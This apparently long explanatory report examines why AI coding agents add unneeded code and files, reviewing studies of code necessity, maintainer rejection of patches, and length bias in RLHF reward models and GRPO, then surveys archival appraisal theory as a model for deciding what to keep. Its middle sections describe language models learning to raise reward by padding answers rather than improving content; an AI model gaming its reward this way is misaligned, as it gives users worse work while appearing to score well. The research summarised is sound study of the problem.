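Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded pieces of code per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude. The three models that scored below the developers on code necessity were all versions of Gemini Flash. Across the 18 models, code necessity was barely correlated with the share of tasks solved (a rank correlation of −0.10).

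On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a correlation of −0.59 across 17 models). The correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared models on the same tasks, which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to some models solving harder tasks that invite larger patches. They don't establish why the models that solve more tasks leave more unneeded code.

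When three of the models ran in Claude Code instead of Copilot on the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, their code necessity changed by at most 0.016. The two products give a model different instructions and tools, so the tendency to write unnecessary code probably comes mostly from the model, although three models are a small sample.

### Why the two approaches seem to disagree

Zhu and colleagues call over-editing widespread, while Goel and colleagues find that agents' code is about as necessary as developers' code. Task size explains part of the difference. A short input check is a large addition when the right fix is one token in a ten-line function, but it would be a small part of a patch that adds a feature across several files.

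The unit of measurement matters at least as much. If the 60 lines that GPT-5.4 added had formed one unbroken block with the corrected line, Goel and colleagues' method would have treated them as a single piece. Undoing that piece would have restored the bug, so the patch would have received a perfect code necessity score of 1. Code necessity can therefore miss padding in a piece that also contains something essential. Giving longer pieces more weight would not solve this, because every line in the piece would still count as needed. Excess edit distance, by contrast, counts every added token.

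The studies also use different standards for models. A planted bug has a known minimal fix, and anything beyond it counts as excess. Developers' patches are not minimal either, as their score of 0.864 shows, so an agent compared with developers can go well beyond the minimum and still match them.

The working conditions also differed. Zhu and colleagues' models returned a whole function in one reply, which makes rewriting easy, and a request to "fix and complete" the function could be read as an invitation to add things. Goel and colleagues' agents mostly edited passages in existing files. No model appears in both studies, and the agents generally used newer ones. Applying both measures to the same set of repairs would help separate these explanations.

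### Whether reviewers reject changes for being too large

None of these measures directly shows whether a project's maintainers would object to the extra code. A study often cited on this point is *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to accept them, without telling them which patches came from people and which from AI.

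About half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been accepted. That figure allows for disagreement among reviewers, who accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had adopted. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to feedback, which human contributors normally get.

Maintainers rejected half of agents' patches, but METR did not count how many they rejected for over-editing. Reviewers chose among three main reasons: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality includes verbose code as well as failure to follow a project's standards, and METR does not divide the category further. Some over-editing could also fall under broken code, which covers patches that change and damage unrelated parts of a program.

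Before the review, METR also deleted stray debugging files from the patches and told maintainers to ignore the projects' requirements for tests. The maintainers therefore could not object to the stray files and had little reason to comment on missing or excessive tests.

Goel and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of what a developer would have left out. Of the code pieces their tests marked as unneeded, 43% lay outside every function the developer changed, compared with 18% of all the agents' code pieces. The pieces marked as unneeded were therefore more often in places where the developer saw no need for a change. They have also prepared 80 pieces for people to label as required or over-editing, but so far only AI models have labeled them.

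## Finding out whether training is the cause

The measurements of answers and patches were made on finished models, so they can't show whether training, a system prompt or a default setting made a model write too much. RLHF is a common explanation. Controlled experiments partly support it for prose, but it is still mostly an inference for extra code and files.

### How a preference for length gets into a model

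RLHF could lengthen answers because people who compare two answers pick the longer one somewhat more often. The reward model would learn this preference, and the language model would then learn to raise its score by adding words, which is easier than improving the content.

The comparisons favor longer answers slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three public collections. It won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people judged answers to general questions, and 59.6% in Stack, where the preferences came from upvotes on technical forums. In RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote one deliberately helpful and one deliberately unhelpful reply, the longer reply was the helpful one 63.1% of the time.

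Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank whole models. In a reward model, each answer gets its own score, r:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

Suppose each token adds 0.002 to the score, a number invented for illustration. If one of two equally good answers is 500 tokens longer, its score is 500 × 0.002 = 1 higher, and the formula gives it a 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 73% chance of winning. A difference of 100 tokens gives 55%, close to the preference for longer answers in WebGPT.

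A bias that is barely noticeable in one comparison can have a large effect during reinforcement learning, because each round of training pushes the model in the same direction until the penalty for drifting from its starting point outweighs the gain.

Reward models can also exaggerate the preference for longer answers in their training data. When Singhal and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each WebGPT question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. It predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time, only six points better than always picking the longer answer. For most training pairs, it never became confident either way. Most of the pairs it confidently got right were ones where people had preferred the longer answer, and most of those it confidently got wrong were ones where they had preferred the shorter answer. The reward model seems to have used length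 as an easy cue where differences in quality were hard to learn.

### What the 2023 experiments showed

Singhal and colleagues used RLHF to further train 7-billion-parameter models that had already learned from example answers. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They compared each model with itself before and after RLHF, so the growth must come from that stage.

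To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. If the content had improved, answers of the same length should have scored higher after training. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, about 2% of the total, was a rise within bands. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

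The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare within each length band. With a stronger penalty on drift, the lengths overlapped more and the figure rose to 15%. In both cases, most of the gain on WebGPT came from writing longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

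reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and one of 78 scores 0.5. AI judges compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. As a further control, the team had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method beat the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

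| Setting | Ordinary reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites this experiment as evidence that RLHF for helpfulness mostly makes answers longer. The WebGPT row complicates that reading. The model trained only on length wrote about half as much as the one trained with the reward model, yet won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers produced more text than the length-only reward but no improvement. Training toward a target length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate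 fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The AI judges may also have favored longer answers. The experiment shows that training a small model with the reward models of the time worked little better than training it toward a target length. This finding is narrower than the claim that RLHF only adds words.

Changing the preference data gives more direct evidence of cause. When the team balanced the Stack pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the model's answers averaged 148 tokens after RLHF, which was shorter than before RLHF. AI judges preferred these answers to the ordinary RLHF model's answers 57% of the time. Balancing helped less on RLCD, where answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens.

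### Why the bonus for length is not constant

The example of 0.002 per token assumes that every extra token adds the same bonus. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this assumption with a method called FiMi-RM. They trained a reward model in the usual way, then trained a small second network to predict its scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

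On such a curve, going from 50 to 100 tokens raises the score, but going from 500 to 1,000 might not, so the 73% in the example would be too high. The data came from short conversations, and the published curves stop at about 300 tokens, so they don't show how reward models treat a 2,000-word report. The curve also mixes bias with quality, since a ten-token answer may score badly for leaving out something the user needed.

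FiMi-RM then uses the curve to correct the reward model. The reward model trains to match people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the prediction from length, and the two networks take turns training. In one version, the ordinary reward model matched people's choices on 81% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. The corrected model matched 74% and 66%, respectively.

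To test how this affects a language model, Zhao and colleagues had each reward model label the same 8,000 pairs, then trained copies of one language model on the labels with direct preference optimization (DPO). Answers averaged 254 tokens from the copy trained on the ordinary labels and 174 from the copy trained on the corrected labels. With a different base model, the averages were 267 and 189. The copies of each model differed only in their labels, so the reward model's scoring accounts for roughly 30% of the longer answers' length. The shorter answers also beat the starting model's answers more often. With the first base model, they won 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the longer answers.

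### Padding, jargon and lists

If longer answers win mainly for their information, as Hu and colleagues argue, padding alone should not make an answer win. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove it, so each pair differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

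People chose the lengthened version only 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. This suggests that the raters who produce ordinary preference data favor answers with more content rather than longer answers as such, and that a reward model learns to score length when it can't easily assess content.

However, people may have rejected the lengthened answers for their pompous style as much as for their extra words. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, a plain sentence about exercise strengthening muscles becomes one about "muscular fortification."

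On jargon, the reward models scored the more technical version higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. The reward models did not favor jargon overall, but they penalized it much less than people did.

On structure, the reward models' choices mostly matched people's. The reward models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people also picked the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one. A model that learns to use lists from such data has learned what raters liked. But those raters were reading one answer at a time, and someone who gets a bulleted reply to every message may feel differently.

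Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, showed that a small amount of data can give a reward model a preference for structure. They removed every pair that contained a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that differed only in list formatting, this model chose the list 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

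Zhang and colleagues then used reward models with these biases to train language models, which began to use more lists and bold type. The effect was stronger when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed set of pairs. Writing new answers gives the language model more chances to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

A reward model trained without the added pairs also increased the use of lists, even though it had shown almost no preference for them in the test. Perhaps the answers with lists were also better in other ways that it rewarded. If so, removing the bias toward lists would not remove all the lists.

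### Other causes that would look the same

The example answers that a model imitates before RLHF can make it wordy too. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, measured answer length after each stage of adapting the model Qwen3-32B for use inside a company. Many of the example answers came from a larger model. During reinforcement learning, the team penalized answers that were long compared with that larger model's answer to the same request. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

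| Stage | Difficult public prompts | The company's own requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 961 | 208 |
| After example answers | 1,332 | 259 |
| After reinforcement learning, general reward model | 1,261 | 286 |
| After reinforcement learning, reward model adapted to the company | 1,261 | 362 |

On the public prompts, the example answers caused all of the growth, and reinforcement learning reversed a little of it. The last two rows start from the same model and differ only in the reward model. On the company's requests, the adapted reward model made answers 27% longer, and those answers scored slightly lower in the company's evaluation. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that the reward model had picked up superficial stylistic preferences from the company's data.

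Work on reasoning models also suggests that example answers affect response length. In *DeReason* (2026), a model trained on long examples produced high-scoring responses of about 4,200 tokens at the start of reinforcement learning and about 3,000 at the end. When the same kind of reinforcement learning began from the base model, high-scoring responses started at about 1,200 tokens and stayed that long or grew. Reinforcement learning can therefore shorten or lengthen output, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

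*Ministral 3* (2026) found that training examples can also carry a habit into the wrong setting. Adding more long reasoning examples improved the chat model's science and mathematics scores, but the model also began to reflect and backtrack excessively in its answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compared two 4-billion-parameter models on image questions that differed only in their training data. Judging by the published compute figures, the model trained on the original examples wrote nearly twice as many tokens per answer as the one trained on concise examples.

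Another possible cause is the arithmetic of the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training on checkable problems, has the model write several answers to each question and compares every answer's reward, r, with the group's average. It then divides the result by the answer's length:

weight per token = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation × length)

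Suppose the model writes four answers, and only one is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each wrong answer receives a total weight of −0.58, which is divided evenly among its tokens. Each token gets −0.0029 in a 200-token answer but only −0.00029 in a 2,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Among correct answers, dividing by length favors short ones.

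Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and corrected it in Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained the same small model on mathematics problems with each version. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited that growth, and wrong answers became much shorter. Five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm often used in RLHF, also divided by length, although its formula does not.

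*RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and also traces it to training on wrong answers. The effect can be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295 over 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212.

Response length depends on the training problems as well as the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose responses shrank drastically when it trained on one set of problems but grew when a second set was added. If longer answers to the training problems are more often correct, the reward itself favors length.

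GRPO's bias would not explain a summary file left behind after a successful repair, because dividing by length favors the shorter run when an agent succeeds.

Rewards based on tests are a more plausible cause of extra code, because they don't penalize it. Suppose an agent's fixes pass 70% of the time, and adding fallback checks raises this to 72%. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.72 whether the checks take three lines or sixty. This follows from how the reward works, but it doesn't show how much code such training has added.

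The problem would then be what the reward measures, since reinforcement learning can also teach models to edit less. Zhu and colleagues trained models to make minimal repairs and found that what the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new kinds of bugs better than what they learned by imitating examples.

Some causes of overproduction take effect after training. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites an OpenAI figure that raising a model's reasoning effort from medium to high increases its output by a factor of 1.6. The weights are the same at both settings, so someone comparing two models at different settings could mistake this increase for an effect of training. A system prompt with instructions to write thorough documentation would cause the same confusion.

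Users may also want longer answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. RLHF would then have trained the model to follow a real preference, but one averaged over many raters and requests, so someone who wanted a single sentence could still get the long answer that most raters preferred.

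### Testing the explanation on code and files

To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers need to compare the same model immediately before and after it, using the same prompts, system prompt and effort setting. A stricter test trains two copies from the same starting point and changes only the reward. Both kinds of comparison exist for prose, and they show that preference training can make answers longer and more heavily formatted, and that changing the preference data or the reward model can reduce the effect. Most of these comparisons used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how much RLHF lengthens a leading assistant's answers.

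Developers also consider length when choosing which version to release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training an open model in separate stages, using example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. The team trained several versions and chose among them partly by how long their answers were and how those answers felt to people who tried them. A before-and-after comparison of the chosen versions would therefore measure the effects of this selection as well as those of the training.

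Researchers have not established whether training causes AI models to write verbose code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of AI-written code. Kadam considers length bias in RLHF and in GRPO plausible contributors to verbose code, but found no direct study of either one's effect on code quality. Kadam also found no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code. In Zhu and colleagues' repairs, extended reasoning left GPT-5.5's excess edits unchanged, which hints that it may not.

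Code can also grow without further training. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The code became wordier in most runs, and instructions about quality made it less wordy at the start but did not slow the increase. The models' weights did not change, so part of the growth comes from repeatedly building on earlier output, though training may have shaped how the agents do this.

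The explanation for prose may not carry over to code. AI developers often skip preference training for agent work. When they do use it, raters who read code carefully might favor less of it, since the programmers in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always found the smaller repair easier to review. But raters who see only the agent's closing message may be impressed by a list of new documents that they won't have to maintain.

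Researchers could test directly whether training causes overproduction by using an open model with separate training stages. They could give the versions from before and after each stage the same programming tasks in the same agent software, then count unrequested files and measure code necessity and excess edit distance. Earlier versions would solve fewer tasks, so the comparison should use only tasks that both versions solve. If unrequested files already appear after training on example answers, RLHF did not introduce them, though it may have made them more common.

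A less demanding test would adapt Bharadwaj and colleagues' method. Researchers could give a reward model two copies of the same repair, one with an unrequested summary file, and see which scores higher. If the one with the file consistently does, they could train a language model with that reward model to see whether it starts adding these files. Without such results, the claim that RLHF causes unrequested files and unneeded code remains an inference from experiments on prose.

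## How archivists decide what to keep

When an AI assistant leaves extra files behind, someone has to decide which are worth keeping. Archivists have argued about the same decision for a century, mostly over government paper records, and still disagree about who should make it and on what grounds.

To archivists, a record is a document that a person or organization makes or receives in the course of business, and archives are the records kept for their lasting value. According to *Selecting and Appraising Archives and Manuscripts* (Yun and Weber, 2026), archivists appraise records by weighing their lasting value and likely usefulness against the institution's mission and its resources for looking after them. Archivists have disagreed throughout the history of the subject about how far their own judgment should determine what survives, a dispute Ridener traces in *From Polders to Postmodernism*.

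### Jenkinson's argument against selection

Hilary Jenkinson of Britain's Public Record Office published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922. The First World War had just left the government with an enormous amount of paper. The Spectator's review of the book, *War Archives* (1922), gives an estimate that the war documents were as bulky as everything the Record Office had accumulated over the centuries.

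Jenkinson nevertheless held that archivists should not choose among records. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (Hohmann, 2016) reconstructs his reasoning. An office produces records to get its work done. A clerk's order of boots for a regiment may contain mistakes or even lies, but the clerk did not write it to influence future readers. Jenkinson called this quality impartiality. Records also depend on one another. The boot order may make sense only beside the complaint that prompted it and the invoice that followed, so removing one paper weakens the others as evidence.

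If an archivist keeps an army's papers on strategy and throws away those on boots, the collection reflects the archivist's interests as well as what the army did. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, quotes Jenkinson's complaint that selection brings in "an element of his personal judgment." Jenkinson also thought that nobody could predict which records future historians would want, and that historians asked for advice would favor their own research. Stansfield (2015), in *Archivists and Historians*, quotes Jenkinson's best-known statement of the point: "The archivist is not and ought not to be a historian."

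Jenkinson left the decision about what to keep to the office that created the records. An administration could destroy what it no longer needed without making the rest less trustworthy, as long as it decided on practical grounds and ignored how it would look to history. His "Golden Rule" was that an office should keep its papers complete and well ordered enough that a successor could carry on the work with the least possible inconvenience if the entire staff vanished. The rule forbids keeping too many papers as well as too few. Jenkinson let archivists remove exact copies, but he wanted offices to prevent the rest of the surplus from accumulating.

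Jenkinson's rule is weak because it depends on officials ignoring history. An official who knows that certain papers would embarrass the department has a motive to destroy them, and under the rule nobody outside the office would check. Hohmann cites the Canadian archivists W. Kaye Lamb, who objected that administrators take too short a view of history to have sole discretion, and Terry Cook, who thought Jenkinson's trust in officials belonged to an age before "lying presidents and corrupt commissars." Jenkinson himself admitted he had "no suggestions to offer" on how to reconcile impartiality with selection. According to Tschan, he accepted late in his career that selection for research was inevitable but still denied that it was the archivist's job.

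### Schellenberg's two kinds of value

Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, faced an even larger accumulation. Tschan reports that the federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. Schellenberg made selection part of the definition of archives, which he described as the records that someone had judged worthy of permanent preservation for reference and research.

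In 1956 Schellenberg distinguished two kinds of value in records. Primary value is a record's usefulness to the office that created it, for administrative, financial, legal or operating purposes. Secondary value is its usefulness to anyone else. For example, a pension office needs an application while it is paying the pension, and a family historian may want the same application eighty years later. The office has no particular reason to consider the historian, so Schellenberg made archivists responsible for judging secondary value.

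Secondary value also takes two forms. A record has evidential value if it shows how an agency was organized and what it did, and informational value if it contains information about the people, places, events or conditions the agency dealt with. A memo that sets the rules for pensions has evidential value. A hundred thousand completed pension applications have mainly informational value, because they add little to an understanding of the agency but contain a great deal about the applicants.

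In *Evidential Values*, Schellenberg (1956) told archivists to study the whole agency before judging the evidential value of any of its files. He wanted them to find out which units made decisions, which only carried them out, which functions were central, and which records summarized others. The Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationing during the Second World War, selected less than 1% of its records, taken from each of its four main programs at every level from national to local.

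An agency could save even more space by keeping a good summary of its files and destroying the files themselves. W. J. Wilson, a historian in the Office of Price Administration, suggested in 1946 that once a written history had extracted the important information, the agency could destroy everything except some samples and outstanding documents. Schellenberg replied that this went too far, because an official historian may be biased, unskilled or too close to the events, and later readers need the original records to reach a different interpretation. Schellenberg also considered agencies' annual reports inadequate, because they were brief and contained little unfavorable to the agency.

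Schellenberg also noticed that the most valuable record may not exist. Officials often settle important matters in conversation or by telephone, while routine transactions leave complete files, so the amount of paper on a subject is a poor guide to its importance.

### Uniqueness, form and importance

For informational value, Schellenberg (1956), in *Informational Values*, set out three tests.

| Test | What the archivist asks | Example |
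|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Can people find the information elsewhere in as complete and usable a form? Does another copy exist? | Regional and national offices held some of the same price records, so archivists compared them to avoid keeping duplicates. |
| Form | Does the record pack many facts into little space? Can people other than its creator use it? | A chemist's notebook may make sense only to the chemist. |
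| Importance | Who is likely to use the record, and for what? | Land-office records together show how settlers took over the American West. |

The order of the tests matters because an archivist can check the first two against facts, whereas the third belongs to what Schellenberg called "the realm of the imponderable." An archivist who finds two copies of a report can discard one without deciding whether its subject is important.

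Even so, duplicates are not always redundant. The National Archives kept a separate series of reports by American agricultural attachés, although the State Department's files contained copies. The arrangement of the separate series made the reports easier to use.

Schellenberg's most detailed example is the original forms from the US population census. They pass the test of uniqueness, even though the government publishes statistics drawn from them, because the statistics leave out names, and a scholar tracing an immigrant group may be able to identify its members only by name. They also do well on the test of form, because they record many facts about each person in a small space and cover nearly the whole population every ten years. They meet the test of importance because genealogists use them heavily, and other people use them to establish facts about individuals when birth or death records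 are missing. The National Archives preserved the forms from the 1790 to 1880 censuses.

The result of these tests also depends on a record's age, because fewer other sources survive from earlier periods. Archivists in several countries proposed keeping everything older than a fixed date: 1700 in Germany, 1750 in England, 1830 in France and 1861 in Italy. But for recent records, Schellenberg argued that the more a society documents itself in other ways, the smaller the share of government records it needs to keep, and the more strictly archivists should apply the test of uniqueness.

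Schellenberg (1956) warned in *Conclusions* that the considerations behind appraisal "cannot be reduced to exact standards." He did not even want archivists to apply them consistently, because different archives could sensibly reach different decisions about similar records. This would spread the cost of preservation and let one archive keep what another discarded. The introduction to his bulletin, in the National Archives' *Archives and Records Management Resources*, adds that no technique can make appraisal mechanical.

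He meant that archivists should analyze how the records relate to other sources, and ask specialists about anything they can't judge themselves, rather than rely on instinct. When the National Archives appraised more than 65,000 cubic feet of government accounting records from 1776 to 1900, its own subject specialists reviewed them first. It then brought in experts on military history, the American West and public administration.

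### Judging society and its functions first

By the 1970s some archivists thought Schellenberg had tied appraisal too closely to the interests of historians. F. Gerald Ham, an American archivist whom Tschan quotes, complained that this made the archivist a "weathervane" for changing fashions in historical research.

Hans Booms, a German archivist, argued that nobody could appraise records for future research without being clairvoyant. He also argued that records have only the value people assign to them, and concluded that archivists should apply the values of the society that produced the records. This has an advantage over prediction because an archivist can study what people argued about and considered urgent in 1970, but not what historians will ask in 2070. It also restrains personal taste, because the archivist has to support each choice with evidence about the period.

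The difficulty is finding out what a society values. Booms first planned to use opinion polls and studies of social change, but gave this up as unworkable. He turned instead to the functions of the main institutions a society sets up to meet its needs.

Terry Cook developed a related method in Canada, called macroappraisal, in which archivists judge the functions that produce records before they look at the records themselves. Suppose a ministry that licenses drivers holds fifty million documents but does only four things: set rules, test drivers, issue licenses and hear appeals. The archivist first decides which functions reveal most about how the ministry affects people's lives, perhaps setting rules and hearing appeals, and then looks for the records that document those functions best.

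One person can study four functions but could not read fifty million documents. The method can also reveal gaps in the records. If the ministry handles most appeals by telephone and writes nothing down, an archivist who starts with the function will discover this, which the filing cabinets alone may not show. Helen Samuels, who developed a similar approach in the United States, asked archivists to identify the records an institution did not produce as well as those it did.

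Critics reply that somebody still has to rank the functions. The Canadian archivist Terry Eastwood, in *How Goes it with Appraisal?*, asks what a records creator's importance is supposed to be relative to. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, whom Tschan quotes, similarly argues that choosing records by their source assumes that a good source produces good content. These objections show that macroappraisal still requires a value judgment, but they do less to weaken its practical advantage, which is that the archivist makes a few large judgments instead of millions of small ones.

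In the 1980s Frank Boles and Julia Marks Young added costs to the comparison. Their "black box" model, which Yun and Weber include in a history of appraisal, has three parts: the value of the information, the cost of keeping it, and the implications of the decision. Suppose two collections are equally useful, but one is labeled paper and the other is decaying film that somebody has to copy. An archive that can afford only one would do better to keep the paper, and may have money left for a third collection. The implications could include a donor who takes offense at a refusal, or a department that expects the archive to accept its routine files because it accepted another department's.

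The model makes explicit what an archive with a limited budget has to consider anyway. But usefulness, money and goodwill have no common unit, so the model doesn't settle how much each should count. Archivists who use it also risk choosing papers because they are cheap to process rather than because they are valuable. A well-staffed organization's papers usually arrive in better order than a poor one's, so they cost less to process.

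### Predicting value from past use

Eastwood, writing in the early 1990s, asks how archivists can soundly judge the future value of records from what they know about them now. Eastwood compares value with flammability. People have to test a material or rely on experience with similar ones to know that it burns, because looking at it or knowing how it was made isn't enough. Similarly, an archivist may know who created a record, which files it belongs with and what it costs to store, and still not know whether anyone will need it.

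Eastwood proposes that archivists appraise records by their use. Need is too abstract to measure, but an archivist can find out who has used a type of record, how often and for what. For example, courts regularly call for records of land ownership but rarely admit private family letters, which interest readers for other reasons. An archivist appraising a new set of land records can reason from that history. Use by the office that created the records also counts, so the method doesn't serve only scholars.

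Schellenberg's categories describe the ways a record could be valuable, but almost any record could be valuable in some way. Archivists also have the harder task of showing that the value will last.

Samuels dismissed appraisal for research as "subjective guesses." Eastwood grants that people find new purposes for old records. For example, executors use wills to settle estates, historians use them to study how families passed on wealth, and genealogists use them to trace ancestors. But the argument is only that a forecast based on evidence is better than one without it.

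That reply works best for types of record with a long history of use, which new types lack. Past use also depends on earlier decisions, because nobody consults a record that an archivist has destroyed or never listed in a catalog. Little use is therefore only weak evidence that a record has little value.

Booms publicly disagreed with Eastwood when the article was still a conference speech. In Eastwood's account, Booms saw archives as sources for history, while Eastwood saw them as evidence that people need to settle their continuing affairs and that historians later happen to find useful. Eastwood suspects that archivists on both sides would often keep the same records, because they have the same evidence of use. The article doesn't test this, and a test would be difficult because, as the article notes, archivists have kept few records of their own appraisal decisions.

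A similar dispute arose with computers. Henry (1998), in *Schellenberg in Cyberspace*, describes a group of writers, influenced by David Bearman, who wanted to count electronic files as records only if they were evidence of business transactions. Most databases would fail that test. Henry objected that the new definition abolished informational value. For example, a table of river levels might not document a transaction but could still be the only source on a flood.

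### Making the decision once for each type of record

A clerk with a full filing cabinet cannot repeat these arguments for every folder. *The Paper Chase* describes how offices without a system commonly let papers accumulate until they become a burden, then destroy some in a hurry or hand them all to an archivist.

A retention schedule, also called a disposal schedule, fixes the decision in advance for each type of record, so nobody has to appraise each record individually. An entry names the type of record, the event that starts the retention period, the length of that period, and what happens to the record when it ends. For example, an entry might require an office to keep invoices for six years after the end of the financial year and then destroy them. If the financial year ends in December, an invoice paid in March 2020 is due for destruction at the end of 2026.

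Iacovino's *The Development of the Principles of Appraisal in the Public Sector* compares who makes these decisions in different countries. In the United States, agency staff draft the schedules under archivists' supervision, and archivists appraise the records that may deserve permanent preservation. In Australia, an agency drafts its schedule and gives an opinion on the records' wider value. The national archives can reject the agency's recommendations, and both must agree before the schedule takes effect.

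Britain adopted a system of two reviews from the Committee on Departmental Records (1954), known as the Grigg committee, which had examined how quickly government departments were accumulating records. A department first reviews a file five years after closing it, mainly to decide whether it still needs the file for its own work. At a second review, after 25 years, the department and the Public Record Office also consider the file's research value. The system assumes that the files a department still needs after five years will include most of those that researchers later want. The English archivist Michael Cook objected that a file may be rich in information even if the department no longer needs it. The department might discard such a file at the first review.

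### An executive order in a real schedule

The National Archives' website has a records schedule, apparently from 1976, for the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. One entry covers records on executive orders and proclamations, including papers on an order's clearance, preparation, presentation and publication.

One order might generate memos at four stages, as officials circulate a draft for approval, revise it, present the final text to the president and arrange for publication. These memos all belong to the same class, so OMB staff make one decision about the whole file, and the papers that explain one another stay together.

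If an analyst photocopies the final order to keep in a desk drawer, the photocopy and the official copy belong to different classes because they serve different purposes, even though their words are the same. The schedule lists extra copies kept only for convenience of reference in a separate category, along with stocks of publications.

A colleague at another agency might also write the analyst a personal letter that ends with a comment on the draft order. OMB required its staff to mark private papers clearly and file them apart from official ones. When a private letter also dealt with official business, staff had to extract that part and add it to the official files. A document's treatment under the schedule did not depend on its format or where someone had filed it.

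The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) marks records with archival value as "permanent" on such schedules. It defines archival value as lasting value that justifies keeping records after the agency has finished the business they were for. Permanent records eventually go to the National Archives. The analyst's photocopy, by contrast, has no further use once the analyst stops consulting it, because the official file contains the same text.

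Many schedules also have a category for transitory records, which an office needs only briefly. A typical example is a message that reserves a meeting room, which staff can delete after the meeting. They still have to check its contents, because a message that also approves a contract needs the longer retention period for contracts.

Iacovino reprints a list of questions for borderline cases that Margaret Cross Norton, the state archivist of Illinois, wrote in 1944. They include whether the document is the official copy, who uses it, whether the information exists elsewhere, and who would be inconvenienced if it were destroyed. The analyst's photocopy is not the official copy, and only the analyst uses it. If it were destroyed, the analyst would have to take a short walk to the files, and no one else would be affected.

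### Sampling, authorized disposal and reappraisal

When records are valuable as a group but few of the individual files matter, archivists may keep a sample. A British pamphlet that Schellenberg cites recommended keeping a few key documents and some specimens from each large class of routine papers. It advised archivists to choose specimens that showed how the organization normally worked, and not to pick them for being unusual.

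Archivists can keep a random or regularly spaced sample of records so that researchers can study the whole group. If an archive has 100,000 similar case files and keeps every hundredth, 1,000 remain. A researcher can use them to estimate how long the average case lasted, which a handful of chosen specimens could not show reliably. But someone looking for a grandparent's file has a 99% chance of finding that it is gone, so sampling is unsuitable for records that people need in order to prove something about themselves.

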